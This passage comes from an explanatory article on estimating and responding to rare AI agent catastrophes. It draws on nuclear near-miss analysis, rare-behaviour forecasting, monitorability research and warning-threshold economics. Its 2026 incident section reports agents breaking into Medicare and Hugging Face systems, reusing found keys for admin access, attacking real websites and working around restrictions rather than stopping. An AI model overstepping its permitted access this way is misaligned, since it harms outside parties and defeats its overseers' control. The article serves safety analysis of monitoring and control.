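1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

Waiting for losses would take far too long to confirm that rate. But 10,000 runs would include about ten attempts, and the company can test the monitor and the backup separately. Each near miss then gets its own probability:

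| What happened | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to delete the database and the monitor blocked it | 1 in 1,000 |
| The monitor missed the attempt, but the backup worked | 1 in 100 |
| The backup was broken for 500 runs, with no attempt | about 1 in 20 |

A blocked attempt still counts toward the risk, because the monitor might have missed it. The last row corresponds to a second NRC measure, which covers periods when equipment is out of order but nothing has set off an accident. This case is the most dangerous of the three in this example, although a monitor watching only the agent would detect nothing unusual.

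### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are unrelated. At PocketOS, the backups were in the same volume as the database, so one request deleted both. Suppose one company in ten stores its backups this way. The average chance of losing the backup along with the database is then 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/100, or about 11%, and the overall risk is about 11 in a million rather than one in a million. Practice restores wouldn't reveal the problem, because these backups work until someone deletes the volume.

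A monitor can also share a weakness with the agent it watches. If the agent mistakes a live database for a test copy because of a misleading label, the monitor may make the same mistake. Its chance of missing the agent's action could then be far above the usual one in 10. The Browns Ferry fire of 1975, one of the three nuclear events above one in 10, similarly damaged cables serving several safety systems at once.

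The calculation also leaves out any sequence that analysts haven't thought of. A near miss can reveal one, but only if the news reaches the right people. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and its core was not damaged. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence partly melted the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators had not heard about the earlier event.

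### What a clean record rules out

Without any near misses to analyse, a developer may have only a number of runs without a catastrophe. If each run has the same chance p of ending in one, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If each run independently has probability p of catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in n runs falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three, which says that after n clean runs, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ten thousand clean runs still allow a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 catastrophes in the next million runs. To rule out a rate above the 1 in 100,000 from the earlier base-rate example with the same confidence, a developer would need about 300,000 clean runs.

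Repeating a task adds less evidence if the danger depends on the task. If the 10,000 runs were 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and only certain tasks led to catastrophe, the developer would have tested closer to 100 independent cases, and the bound would be about 3 in 100. The rule also assumes that later runs are like the tested ones.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A test with no failures may still contain information about how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast behaviour that a small test is unlikely to show. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so even a prompt that first gets a harmless answer has some probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. The researchers measure that probability for each test prompt by sampling many answers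 or by reading the probability the model assigns to a particular answer.

They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. If p is the probability for a prompt, they define its score as

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, suggests that for many kinds of data the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In this invented example, the test has 1,000 prompts:

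| Prompts | Probability for the worst expected prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts cuts −log p by a third, and the forecast assumes that every further tenfold increase does the same.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than that. The probabilities were mostly tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a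 factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the highest scores.

They also forecast whether instructions given to a model for different jobs would lead it to choose misaligned actions, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, in two-option questions. In tests where no instructions had made the misaligned option the more likely one, forecasts of how often other instructions would do so were off by an average factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. A model's answers to two-option questions may not predict what an agent does over a long task.

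The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which won't be true if attackers adapt or people find new uses for a model. They also covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, whereas developers may need to forecast billions of requests from a few thousand. Developers must also name a behaviour and be able to recognise it in an answer before they can measure its probability. They can therefore use the method to anticipate a known kind of failure that hasn't yet occurred in a particular model, but not a kind that nobody has described.

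Jones and colleagues suggest using the highest probability seen so far to track how close a deployed model is to producing the behaviour. The lead time would then be measured in further requests, and a developer could use that time to fix the model.

### The agent incidents of 2026

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent was an internal one without the safeguards of public models, and that its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

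The failed attempt was an earlier sign, but nobody stopped the agent. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of past runs. It emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, after another 29 days, and the agency's staff first saw the message the following afternoon. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response.

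OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted data, so this may have been a near miss. Scoring it as the NRC would requires estimating how likely the same access was to lead to patient records and whether anyone would have noticed in time, which can't be done from only the date and a description of the damage.

In another case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, according to the security firm Clearwater (2026). But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier signs inside OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response. As with foreshocks, their value as a warning depends on how often similar signs appeared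 without an incident following.

Axios also describes a model that found key material left by earlier agent activity and used it to obtain new administrator access. The rule of three requires independent runs, and these were not independent because one agent's actions had made the next one's easier.

OpenAI has since published many more cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first six disclosed under a new framework. The total had reached 19 by mid-October, with most of the incidents dating from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

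The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, was quicker. It started a cybersecurity test on 25 July and nine days later told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had in some cases gone beyond the scope of the test. The models were working in a controlled imitation of a real network, where testers were already looking for this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic began a search after OpenAI's disclosure and announced the first results on 30 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes four cases, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow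 in scope, and noted that some models had tried to stop the task. Such an attempt could have served as a warning if somebody had been reading the transcripts at the time.

The rate of four cases in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, is a poor guide to the risk. All four came from the same fault, and a model without internet access can't attack a real website however it behaves. A more useful figure would be how often models attacked real systems when they had internet access, just as the NRC calculates the chance of core damage after a safeguard has failed.

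In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

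The PocketOS agent, the Medicare agent and most of the agents in Anthropic's October report met an obstacle and looked for another way to finish the task. Working around an obstacle is therefore a plausible precursor, though agents also do it harmlessly very often. The workaround may come only a few steps before the harm, which leaves far too little time for reviews that took weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster response, in which a monitor checks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person.

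The number of published cases can't yet show whether such incidents are becoming more common. OpenAI and Anthropic found many of them by searching old records, so a more thorough search would find more cases even if agents' behavior had not changed. Nuclear plants have to report specified kinds of events whether or not anyone is investigating an accident, which makes their yearly counts easier to compare.

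### Signs that change

Unlike a volcano's tremors, an agent's visible warning signs can change with training or when the agent detects monitoring. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that allow monitors to catch undesirable behaviour in the models that the UK AI Security Institute tests before release. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. If that continues, developers may record fewer near misses because the signs are harder to see, even if agents come just as close to causing harm.

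## When is an unreliable warning worth acting on?

Even if the only signs of danger are weak, someone has to decide what to do when an alarm goes off. Weather forecasters use a simple rule for this. Suppose a warning has a probability p of being right, acting on it costs C, and acting prevents a loss of L. Ignoring the warning costs p·L on average, while acting costs C whether or not the danger is real. Acting is therefore cheaper when

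p > C / L

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers who each give up an hour's work at $10 lose $60, and a wolf that kills three sheep costs them $600. The boy should therefore call for help whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms may be false.

### An alarm that is right once in 1,100 times

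In the earlier base-rate example, one run in 100,000 ended in catastrophe, and the monitor caught 90% of those runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. About one alarm in 1,100 was true. Suppose each catastrophe costs $100 million and pausing the agent always prevents it:

| | Pause costs $1,000 | Pause costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (C/L) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that an alarm is true | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,100 |
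| Cost of all pauses in a million runs | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Losses prevented in a million runs | $900 million | $900 million |

Pausing the agent after an alarm is worthwhile if the pause costs less than about $90,000. At $1,000, every alarm is worth a pause, even though nearly all of them are false. At $1 million, which is closer to the cost of an evacuation than of blocking a command, the operator should ignore the same alarms.

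Runs without an alarm still have about a 1 in 990,000 chance of catastrophe, so if a pause cost less than about $100, it would be worth pausing every run. The monitor affects the decision only when a pause costs between $100 and $90,000.

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives an equivalent condition. A warning system with hit rate H is better than never acting only if it raises fewer than H·L/C alarms per event. In the example, that limit is 90,000 alarms per catastrophe with the cheap pause and 90 with the expensive one. The monitor raises about 1,000, so its warnings are worth acting on only with the cheap pause.

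Stephenson nevertheless concludes that warnings of extremely rare events are worth acting on only if the warnings are much rarer than the events. This differs from the example because Stephenson assumes that, as events become more extreme, the hit rate shrinks towards zero but C/L can't. The assumption about C/L doesn't fit a case where a pause does little harm and a catastrophe would be an enormous loss. The assumption about the hit rate could well hold for a kind of failure that is new to the monitor. If the monitor's hit rate on such failures fell to 1%, the same as its false-alarm rate, an alarm would leave the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000. Some of the guard models tested on unseen failures did no better than that.

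### When the response fails or does damage

The rule assumes that acting prevents the loss. If acting works in only a fraction e of cases, the condition becomes p > C/(e·L). A $1,000 pause that prevented one catastrophe in ten would have a threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the alarm in the example would still be worth acting on. But if the pause had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, perhaps by interrupting a half-finished data transfer, it would cause more catastrophes than it prevented and would not be worthwhile even if it were free.

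In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured how much interventions harm performance on ordinary tasks. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from an agent's steps whether the agent would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When its predicted probability of failure was above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a message warning that the action might lead to failure. The system could intervene up to three times per task.

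The experiments tested three agents on questions that require combining several facts (HotPotQA), general assistant tasks (GAIA) and simulated household tasks (ALFWorld). The last column gives the range across four versions of the intervention.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Success with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
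| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

The critic never improved results on the first two benchmarks. It helped slightly on the third, where the agents nearly always failed, so there were few successes to lose.

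Vasudev and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction isn't enough, but their critic was less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly on its own, yet the critic intervened at least three times on 78. Qwen would have got at least 36 of those 78 right on its own, so the false-alarm rate was at least 62% (36 of 58). The AUROC also came from only 21 held-out tasks, and may partly reflect how difficult the tasks were.

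The interventions themselves also reduced accuracy. Qwen answered 57% of the HotPotQA questions correctly with no intervention, 51% when the critic intervened, and 49% when interventions were equally frequent but random. All the harm came in runs where the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. In one case, the agent immediately identified which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic objected, the agent began searching, the critic objected again, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of questions MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

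Even if the critic had intervened only in runs that would otherwise have failed, the success rate on HotPotQA would have risen by only 4 to 8 percentage points. Running each task twice and keeping the better result would have added 7 to 11 points, but this works for irreversible actions only if both runs take place on copies.

Vasudev and colleagues propose a test before deployment. The developer runs about 50 tasks with and without the intervention, and measures the failure rate without it (p), the share of failures it turns into successes (r) and the share of successes it turns into failures (d). The change in the success rate is

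p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive when p > d/(r + d). For Qwen on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the threshold was 82%. Qwen failed 89% of the pilot tasks, and the test correctly predicted an improvement. With so few successes in the pilot, however, the estimate of d was rough.

The formula gives a rescued task and a ruined one equal weight, which is wrong when the failure is a catastrophe. With the critic, MiniMax succeeded on about 26 fewer of every 100 HotPotQA questions. If each lost success cost $1,000, the critic would cost $260 per run. Preventing 90% of the catastrophes in the $100 million example would save $900 per run, so even an intervention this disruptive would be worthwhile. But a 50-task pilot would almost certainly include no catastrophe, so it could measure the disruption but not the benefit. Disruption matters much more when a failure only wastes computing,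 as in the early-stopping experiments by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues.

The response to a warning also has to suit the cause of the failure. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) points out that retrying helps only if the same agent could succeed on another attempt. An agent that solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, would have nine in ten of its failures on hard tasks, where a retry works only 10% of the time. A monitor that mainly recognises hard tasks would therefore trigger retries where they are least useful. This may explain why restarting the runs flagged by FailFast, the early-stopping monitor described earlier, raised the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

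### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

If people ignore a warning, they take no precautions and prevent no losses, so the possibility of being ignored doesn't change the threshold for any single warning, meaning the probability of disaster at which it should be issued. But false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that the share of people who respond equals the threshold raised to a power λ, where a higher λ means less tolerance of false alarms. With a threshold of 10%, 63% of people respond if λ is 0.2 and 10% respond if λ is 1. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, those shares fall to 10% and almost zero.

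Forecasters can compensate by warning only when they are more confident. If λ is 1, the cost of acting is small and all forecast probabilities are equally common, the best threshold for warning is about 58%, however large the loss. But when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%. This is probably the case for monitors of rare catastrophes, because they seldom produce confident warnings. Roulston and Smith chose the formula for illustration and say that the real relationship is poorly understood.

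Tornado warnings are the best-studied case, and about three in four in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher. They controlled for other factors, but they inferred how people responded to warnings from the casualties instead of observing it directly.

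Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done within a month of a warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But after controlling for other factors, the researchers found that people in these counties did not perceive false alarms as more frequent. About 65% of all respondents thought there were few or none in their area. False alarms seem unlikely to discourage people who haven't noticed them, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about it.

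Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to act. But false alarms made up an average of 87% to 88% of warnings in the respondents' counties, and 100% for about 30% of respondents, so the surveys provide little evidence about places where most warnings are right.

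Warning less often reduces false alarms but risks more missed events. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that missed tornadoes also lowered people's trust in the warning service and their intention to respond. Explaining mistakes may help more than warning less often. Mackie (2023) writes in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* that people usually respond just as readily to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false, though repeated false alarms have a different effect from a single one.

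The tornado results may not carry over to people who supervise agents. A household gets a few tornado warnings a year and can check the sky, while a supervisor may get dozens of requests in an hour. In Anthropic's experiment, testers became less likely over a single session to reject a dangerous command.

### When nobody can price the loss

An operator who can't estimate the loss from a catastrophe can still calculate how large it would have to be to justify acting on a warning. If one alarm in 1,100 is correct, a pause that costs $1,000 is worthwhile if the loss exceeds $1.1 million, and a pause that costs $1 million is worthwhile if the loss exceeds $1.1 billion. Judging whether a loss is above such a figure is often easier than estimating its size.

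Treating the loss as unlimited makes the rule useless. C/L becomes zero, so any chance of catastrophe justifies acting. Because runs without an alarm also carry some risk, the operator should pause every run, whatever the monitor shows. If pausing could also cause the unlimited loss, both choices have an unlimited expected loss and the rule can't decide between them. Constant warnings also fail in Roulston and Smith's model, because people who are at all intolerant of false alarms stop responding altogether.

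A less extreme approach gives more weight to large losses. In Stephenson's example, the chance of a hazard is 1 in 30 each day and C/L is 0.1. The average loss over a month is lowest at a false-alarm rate of 8%, which gives a hit rate of about 47%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid an exceptionally bad month should accept a false-alarm rate of 23%, which raises the hit rate to about 75%.

Another approach is to limit the probability of catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% can still have a good average. Suppose the limit is one catastrophe in ten million runs. The monitor in the example misses one catastrophe in every million runs, so the agent shouldn't run without further safeguards, however little work is lost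 to pauses. Someone still has to choose the limit, and a strict one means giving up useful work.

### Log, pause, ask or stop

An operator can also choose among several responses. The table uses invented costs and assumes a failure that would cost $1 million and an alarm that is right once in 1,100 times.

| Response | Cost per alarm | Share of losses prevented | Threshold | Average gain per alarm |
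|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | about $0 | 0% | none | about $0 |
| Pause for a second automatic check | $1 | 80% | 1 in 800,000 | $726 |
| Ask a person | $20 | 10% | 1 in 5,000 | $71 |
| Stop the run | $2,000 | 100% | 1 in 500 | −$1,091 |

A weak alarm justifies pausing but not stopping the run. Stopping is better than doing nothing if the alarm is right at least once in 500 times, but it becomes the best choice only at once in 100, because pausing already prevents most of the losses at low cost. Logging prevents no losses in the current run, but it suits signals too weak even for a pause and provides the counts needed to measure how often a sign precedes harm.

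The second check also makes stronger responses worthwhile. If it confirms 80% of true alarms and 1% of false ones, and its errors are independent of the monitor's, about one in 15 confirmed alarms is true, which is enough to justify stopping the run.

Asking a person does poorly in the table because of the assumed 10% rejection rate, which is within the range found in Anthropic's experiment. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that agents need more than a human in the loop. People are more likely to be useful if they see only the few alarms that automatic checks have confirmed.

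Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) bases the strength of monitoring on three factors: the stakes of an agent's actions, how reversible they are, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. It lists summarising text and scheduling as low-stakes tasks, and handling sensitive data or changing critical systems as high-stakes. Its examples of irreversible actions are payments, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages. For these, a check has to come before the action. Logging may be enough for a low-stakes action that someone can easily undo.

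Partnership on AI classifies work in a test environment as reversible. But the PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it found a key that could delete the live database. Operators therefore need to judge reversibility by everything the agent can reach, including any keys it might find.
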